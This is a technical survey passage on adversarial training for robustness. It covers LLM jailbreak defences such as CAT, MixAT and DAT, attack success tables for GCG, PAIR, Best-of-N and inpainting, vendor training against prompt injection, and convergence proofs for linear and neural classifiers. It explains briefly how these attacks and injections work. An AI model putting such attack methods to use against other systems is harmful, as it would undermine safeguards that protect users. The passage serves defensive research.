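*MixAT* (2025) combines changes to the text with perturbations of its embeddings, which gives the attacker a larger set to search. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retested CAT, CAPO and MixAT in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. On Zephyr 7B, CAT reduced the average success rate of four types of attack from 85.6% to 7.5%, and MixAT reduced it to 1.25%. This supports the 2024 finding that robustness in embedding space carries over to common text attacks.

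The paper's own method, WARDEN, adds a second maximisation, over the weights given to training examples. The weights can't move too far from uniform in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If example i has loss Lᵢ, its weight qᵢ is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ), where τ controls how strongly training favours difficult examples. With τ = 1, two examples with losses of 0 and 2 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. These weights are the unique maximiser, so Danskin's theorem justifies holding them fixed when computing the gradient. But the loss is no longer an average of separate terms, and its value on a random batch is on average too low.

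Adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral. Gains over CAT and MixAT were smaller. The tests used only 40 harmful requests. On Llama 3, one version reduced the success rate of attacks on a CAT model to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless queries.

Hu and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about the earlier methods. They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks: GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, a direct attack and Inpainting. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and the direct attack repeats the original request. Inpainting starts from a harmful reply and generates natural prompts that fit it, using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before or after a given passage. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which each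 attack succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

CAT and LAT work well against the kinds of attack used to evaluate them in 2024, but inpainting breaks nearly all of their protection. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The average in ρ covers a small set of requests, so training can lower the worst-case loss around each of them while leaving other natural wordings unprotected. Finding the exact worst-case attack and computing the exact gradient would not fix this if the training data stayed the same.

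Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective and applies CAT to them. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the inpainting attack from 54% to 22%. Training on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations left the model vulnerable to the Best-of-N attack, which succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

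DAT's large lead comes almost entirely from inpainting, which also generated its training prompts. Under the other four attacks, DAT is about as robust as CAT. Both refuse more harmless requests than the original model. DAT sets ε to infinity and limits only the attack's number of steps, so S is no longer bounded and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply. The training loss is then the loss under a particular attack, not a maximum over a stated set.

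### Training against learned attackers

AI agents that read email or browse the web face a related problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the content that the agent processes. If c(y) is 1 when the agent's response y follows the hidden instructions and 0 otherwise, the probability of a successful attack δ is

g(θ, δ) = E[c(y)], with gradient ∇θg(θ, δ) = E[c(y) · ∇θ log f_θ(y | δ)]

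where f_θ(y | δ) is the probability of the response. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, can estimate this gradient from sampled responses with the attack held fixed. If the attacker's reward is success and the agent's penalty is the same success, both use one function and there is no mismatch. An ideal learned attacker would produce only maximisers of g, and averaging over its attacks would give an element of the convex hull of their gradients. Developers could therefore run stochastic gradient descent on a robust loss in this setting, provided they specified S and kept the attacker close to optimal as the agent's weights changed.

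Google DeepMind's published procedure is closer to repeated fine-tuning on attacks already found. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the procedure for Gemini 2.5. An automated search produced many thousands of successful injections, which the developers paired with safe responses. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs, added reinforcement learning, and then ran new searches against the trained model. The table compares the success rates of the attacks from these new searches, in per cent, with those on Gemini 2.0. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

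| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, with the largest for beam search, which assembles random tokens, and smaller ones for the other two attacks, which write natural language. Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. On 1,799 old prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The developers note that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

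The old prompts show the limit of training on stored attacks. The highest loss over attacks already found is a lower bound on φ, and fine-tuning can reduce this bound while φ stays high. Because S is finite, a developer who kept finding new attacks and fixed them all without undoing earlier fixes would eventually finish. But S has 10⁹⁰ candidates, so this guarantee has no practical value.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack a browser agent. The attacker tests candidate injections in a simulator and revises them based on the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains the agent against its best attacker, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. This resembles the alternation between inner maximisation and outer minimisation, but the post describes a cycle of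 finding and fixing vulnerabilities and doesn't define a perturbation set or robust loss.

A later attacker, GPT-Red, generates attacks while the model is being trained, which brings the process closer to the usual training loop. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's benchmark of direct injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but on an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in tools and other external content.

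Another benchmark shows almost no improvement between the same two models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The best of 15 attempts is closer to the maximum in φ than one attempt is, so the 20.0% figure is the better guide to Sol's worst-case behaviour. The benchmarks may also use different kinds of injection, but the contrast between them suggests that much of Sol's gain is specific to attacks like those it trained on.

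Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% on the same benchmark. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to make Claude resist injections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes training in which Claude encounters injections in simulated web content and earns a reward for identifying and refusing them. It is unclear from this description whether the injections adapt to Claude's current weights. They would have to for training to follow the gradient of a worst-case loss.

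## When is adversarial training proved to reach a robust model?

Adversarial training can end at a poor model even if the attack adapts to the current weights and every gradient is correct. A proof that it reaches a robust model could show that the loss becomes low on the training examples under the attack used in training, that it also becomes low on new examples, or that it is low under every perturbation in S, including those that only a stronger attack would find. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and the published theorems differ in which they establish.

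### Linear classifiers on separable data

The most complete results are for linear classifiers with two classes. The robust loss has a closed form, which contains ε‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks and ε‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. In both cases the loss is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is global. The attack is also exact, so when the robust loss is low, no other attack within S can raise it.

Whether the robust loss can approach zero depends on the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, measured in the attack's norm. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied the loss exp(−y w·x), which is close to the logistic loss on well-classified examples. If ε is below γ, the robust loss can approach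 zero, but only as the weights w grow without limit. If ε is above γ, the robust loss has a single finite minimiser, which ordinary training with a suitable penalty on the size of w would also find.

That minimiser can be useless. For example, the inputs 1 and −1 with labels 1 and −1 have γ = 1. With ε = 0.5, the robust loss is exp(−0.5w) for positive w and falls towards zero as w grows. With ε = 1.5, it is exp(0.5w) for positive w and even higher for negative w of the same size. The minimum is then at w = 0, where the classifier gives every input the same output.

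For ℓ2 attacks of size ε below the margin γ, Li and colleagues prove that the robust loss after t steps of gradient descent is at most of order (log t)²/t. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the same rate for logistic regression. Ordinary training also lowers the ordinary loss at this rate, but Li and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of 1/(γ − ε)², so it weakens as ε approaches γ.

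Their proof has to account for ‖w‖₂ not being differentiable at zero. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. A perturbation of length ε changes u·x by at most ε, so y u·(x + δ) is at least γ − ε for every perturbed training example. Every gradient step therefore moves the weights further along u, and once they leave zero they never return to it.

A low loss does not imply a large margin. Ordinary gradient descent also converges to the direction u, but it can take exponentially many steps in 1/(γ − ε) to reach a margin of ε. Charles and colleagues prove that adversarial training needs only a polynomial number. Once the margin reaches ε, no perturbation smaller than ε can change the predicted class of any training example. A similar guarantee holds with high probability for SGD with one random example per step, if one averages the weights over the run.

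Li and colleagues find that if one chooses ε to suit the planned number of steps T, the distance to the direction u falls roughly as 1/√T in adversarial training, compared with 1/log T in ordinary training. Ignoring constants, these distances are 0.001 and 0.07 after a million steps. Against ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training therefore converges to the same classifier as ordinary training, but much faster.

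The speed depends on taking gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a method that stores every adversarial example found so far and, after each round, picks any linear classifier that separates them all. Even with two training points, this method can keep returning classifiers with a small margin for a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension. High-dimensional space contains a huge number of directions at wide angles to one another, so there is almost always another classifier that separates the stored examples but has a small margin. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* also reports that adversarial training can fail to converge, even though the game it studies between attacker and classifier has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice. The classifier at that equilibrium is provably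 robust.

### ℓ∞ attacks change the final classifier

Under an ℓ∞ attack, Li and colleagues find that the weights converge to a different direction, the one with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. An example from *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* shows the difference, using two inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled 1, with ε = 1/4.

Ordinary training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which uses both features. The attacker can reduce the second entry of the first input to zero, so that feature no longer helps classify this input under attack. Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which uses only the first feature. For weights of length 1, the lowest score under attack rises from 0.224 to 0.250.

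The result of Li and colleagues required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the input dimension, which is impractical for images. The 2026 paper proves that logistic regression converges to the same robust direction with any constant step size, provided some linear classifier is correct on every perturbed training example. After t steps, the distance to the limiting direction is at most a constant times (log log t)/log t. This expression shrinks very slowly: without the constant, it is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The distance shrinks at exactly this rate on the two-point dataset, so no analysis could prove a faster rate in general.

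The constant depends on the data, so this bound doesn't conflict with the paper's constructed datasets, on which the robust loss stays high for a chosen number of steps. In ordinary logistic regression, a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T reduces the loss to about 1/T² instead of 1/T. The constructed datasets show that no choice of constant step size gives a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training on all separable datasets.

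### Linear regression and the size of the attack

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives equations for the whole course of SGD on several linear models. As the input dimension grows, the loss in a single run gets closer to the curve given by these equations. The clearest results are for least squares with Gaussian inputs. Every step uses a new example, so the model cannot overfit, and the robust training loss is also the robust test loss.

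Suppose the correct output for x is k·x, where k is a fixed vector, and let R(θ) be the average of half the squared error without an attack. An ℓ2 attacker can shift the prediction by ε‖θ‖ and always shifts it away from the correct output. The error before the attack is Gaussian with variance 2R, so its average size is √(2/π)·√(2R). Expanding the square gives

ρ(θ) = R(θ) + ε√(2/π)·‖θ‖·√(2R(θ)) + ε²‖θ‖²/2

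Write q for the ratio ‖θ‖/√(2R(θ)). Differentiating ρ gives

∇ρ = (1 + ε√(2/π)·q)·∇R + (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q)·θ

This is the gradient of ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, except that the step size and penalty strength change during training. The penalty is strong relative to the ordinary loss when the weights are small compared with the error, and it weakens as the error shrinks.

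For a simple case, let the entries of x be independent with variance 1, let k have length 1, and consider weights θ = sk. For s between 0 and 1,

ρ = (1 − s)²/2 + ε√(2/π)·s(1 − s) + ε²s²/2

If ε is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the minimum is at s = 1, which is also the solution of ordinary training. If ε is at least √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, the minimum is at s = 0, and the model predicts zero for every input. Between these values, the best weights are k scaled down, and at ε = 1 they are half of k.

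ρ has a kink at the solution, s = 1. The model fits every example perfectly there, so the attacker does equally well by raising or lowering any prediction. The slope of ρ is ε² − 0.80ε just below s = 1 and ε² + 0.80ε just above it. Every example's loss has a kink at this same point, so averaging the losses does not remove it.

Sabelli proves that SGD has the same three outcomes in the limit of small step sizes for more general input covariances. The proof assumes that q converges during training, an assumption that simulations support. The thresholds depend on how much each feature varies. If two features have equal true coefficients but variances of 1 and 0.01, the lower threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.11, and the upper one stays near 1.25. Between the thresholds, training shrinks the coefficient of the low-variance feature most, because a perturbation of a given size is large compared with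 that feature's natural variation, which makes the feature risky to rely on.

With a constant step size, SGD doesn't settle exactly at the ordinary solution or at zero, even when one of them is optimal. Sabelli also shows that no constant step size guarantees that the weights keep approaching the robust optimum. In ordinary least squares without noise, any step size below a fixed threshold guarantees that the weights keep approaching the ordinary solution.

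### Very wide networks

For networks, the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, and Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, get around this by making the network extremely wide. When a layer has a great many units, a tiny change in each weight is enough to change the output substantially, so the weights can fit the data while staying close to their random starting values θ₀. Near θ₀, the output is almost linear in the weights:

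f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇θf(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

It can still be a complicated function of the input x. Both papers use a loss that is convex in the output, so on any fixed set of perturbed inputs the loss is almost convex in the weights.

The rest of the argument comes from online learning, which studies how well a learner can do when an opponent picks a new loss at every round. Let Lₜ(θ) be the average loss of weights θ on the perturbed training inputs that the attack produced at step t. Training takes a gradient step on Lₜ with those inputs held fixed. Adding up the distance inequality for convex functions over T steps gives, for any comparison weights θ* near the start,

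average of Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ average of Lₜ(θ*) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

up to a small error, because the network is only approximately linear. Here D is the distance from θ₀ to θ*, and G bounds the length of the gradients. Every perturbation lies in S, so Lₜ(θ*) is at most the robust loss ρ(θ*). If some network near the start has a low robust loss, training must therefore reach a low loss under the attack it uses.

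This proof doesn't need Danskin's theorem, and the attack doesn't have to find a maximiser or even be a continuous function of the weights. However, the conclusion covers only the attack used in training. If that attack changes nothing, the theorem shows only that ordinary training fits the training data. A guarantee against every perturbation in S would require an oracle that always returns a worst-case perturbation.

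To show that a robust network exists near the initial weights θ₀, Gao and colleagues assume that an infinitely wide network can represent a robust classifier near its initialization, and that the perturbation sets of examples with different labels don't overlap. In the case they work out explicitly, with squared ReLU units, the required width is exponential in the input dimension. Their convergence theorem for deep ReLU networks also assumes that training projects the weights back towards θ₀ after each step. The width it requires grows with the 16th power of the depth, so doubling the depth can multiply the required width by about 65,000.

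Zhang and colleagues reduce the width to a polynomial in the input dimension for two-layer ReLU networks and need no projection. They scale every input to length 1 and require any two training inputs to be at least a distance s apart, where s is more than twice the attack's ℓ2 radius r. Their robust network approximates the function

y₁q(x₁·x) + … + yₙq(xₙ·x)

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is near the training input xᵢ and close to 0 when x is near any other. The width is polynomial in the dimension and in n/τ raised to the power 1/(s(s − 2r)), where τ is the target loss. With s = 0.5 and r = 0.05, that power is 5. For 50,000 examples and τ = 0.1, it gives about 3 × 10²⁸, so the theorem doesn't cover networks of practical size unless the inputs are much further apart.

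The formula also shows that the result implies little about new data. The network memorises each training example and gives the same answer in a small region around it. The theorem doesn't require the labels to follow a pattern, so it would hold even for random labels, which no network could predict on new examples better than by chance. A low robust training loss therefore can't guarantee a low robust test loss without further assumptions.

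The weights of practical networks also seem to change a lot from their random initial values. For example, most of the first-layer filters in the digit network of Mądry and colleagues ended up unused, which would be unlikely if the weights had barely changed.

The papers are more convincing on why robustness needs large networks. Gao and colleagues compare model classes by their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. To fit any labels on n separated inputs of dimension d, and keep each label throughout a ball around its input, a class must have a VC dimension of at least order nd. If it only has to fit the inputs themselves, order n log n is enough. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, these orders are about 150 million and 540,000. Real labels are far from arbitrary, so real tasks may need much less.

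### Networks of any width

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves a robustness guarantee for two-layer networks of any width with any bounded starting weights. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. Training changes only the first layer and draws a new example at every step. The proof assumes that a linear classifier can separate the two classes with a margin γ larger than the ℓ2 attack size ε, which is a much stronger assumption about the data than in the work on wide networks. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data don't require a network.

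They also change the attacker's loss. Let z be the network's score multiplied by the label, which is positive when the answer is correct. The trainer minimises the usual loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), but the attacker maximises −log(1 + exp(z)), a lower bound on the zero-one loss. With two classes, both losses are largest where z is smallest, so the same perturbations maximise both.

The change does affect how PGD moves. At z = 10, where the network is confidently correct, the usual loss has a slope of about −0.00005 in z, so an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient hardly moves. The modified loss has a slope of almost −1 there. It is also concave in z, and the convergence proof uses this concavity.

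To bound the number of PGD steps needed, Mianjy and Arora consider only attacks that make the network wrong by more than a threshold β, after rescaling the first-layer weights to length 1. If such an attack exists, the network's probability for the wrong label under it is at most twice the probability under PGD's attack, plus an error inversely proportional to the number of PGD steps. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the worst perturbation, because PGD only has to meet this weaker bound, and the threshold limits how much the kinks can disrupt it.

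The proof for the outer loop resembles the analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm for linear classifiers. Each training step moves the weights in the direction of a perfect separator, by an amount proportional to γ − ε and to the probability given to the wrong label. The total length of the weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. If the wrong-label probability stayed high, the weights' component along the separator would eventually exceed their total length, which is impossible. About 1/((γ − ε)²τ²) training steps are therefore enough to reach, in expectation, a network that an attacker can fool by more than β on at most a fraction 2τ of new examples.

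Unlike the results for wide networks, this guarantee is about test error, and it covers attacks stronger than the PGD used in training. However, it does not cover attacks that succeed by less than a threshold β. The smallest β allowed is proportional to the size of the output weights. Shrinking those weights makes it as small as desired, but also shrinks all of the network's scores by the same factor. With inputs of length at most 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the smallest β allowed is always about a sixth of the largest score the network could produce. The guarantee covers every successful attack only when α = 1, which makes the network linear.

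### Robust overfitting

Sabelli's analysis and that of Mianjy and Arora both assume a new example at every step. Image classifiers are usually trained on the same images repeatedly, which allows robust overfitting. When Yan and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with SGD, the network became less robust on test images. Under a theorem about robust training loss, such a run would still count as a success as long as the training loss kept falling.

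Robust overfitting still affects standard methods, but training the same network with SAM avoided it. A larger network is a less reliable remedy. Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity lowers the robust training loss but improves robustness on new data much less.

### Attacks stronger than those used in training

Mianjy and Arora's experiments show how many errors a weak attack can miss. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and tested them with two ℓ2 PGD attacks of the same size, one using the usual loss and the other using the modified loss. The table gives the error rates on test images in per cent.

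| Training | PGD, usual loss | PGD, modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 25.6 |
| PGD, usual loss | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| PGD, modified loss | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Under the usual attack, the ordinary network looks almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones, probably because the attack stalls on confident predictions. The network trained with the usual attack makes 17 times as many errors under the modified attack, but it is still far more robust than the ordinary network, so training on weak attacks substantially protected it against a stronger one.

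On CIFAR-10, replacing the usual loss with a ten-class version of the modified loss made no significant difference. The strength of the training attack mattered much more. The next table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of residual networks trained with the usual loss, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and ε = 8/255.

| ε in training | 2 attack steps | 4 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
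|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 14.2 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| 4/255 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| 8/255 | 20.1 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| 16/255 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 48.7 | 45.3 |

With ε = 8/255 in training, increasing the attack steps from 2 to 16 more than doubles robust accuracy, but another 16 steps add nothing. Networks trained at 4/255 keep some robustness to perturbations twice as large. This does not follow from any of the theorems, because those perturbations lie outside the set S used in training. Training at 16/255 gives no extra robustness at 8/255, and with 16 attack steps it lowers accuracy on clean images from 78.4% to 68.4%.
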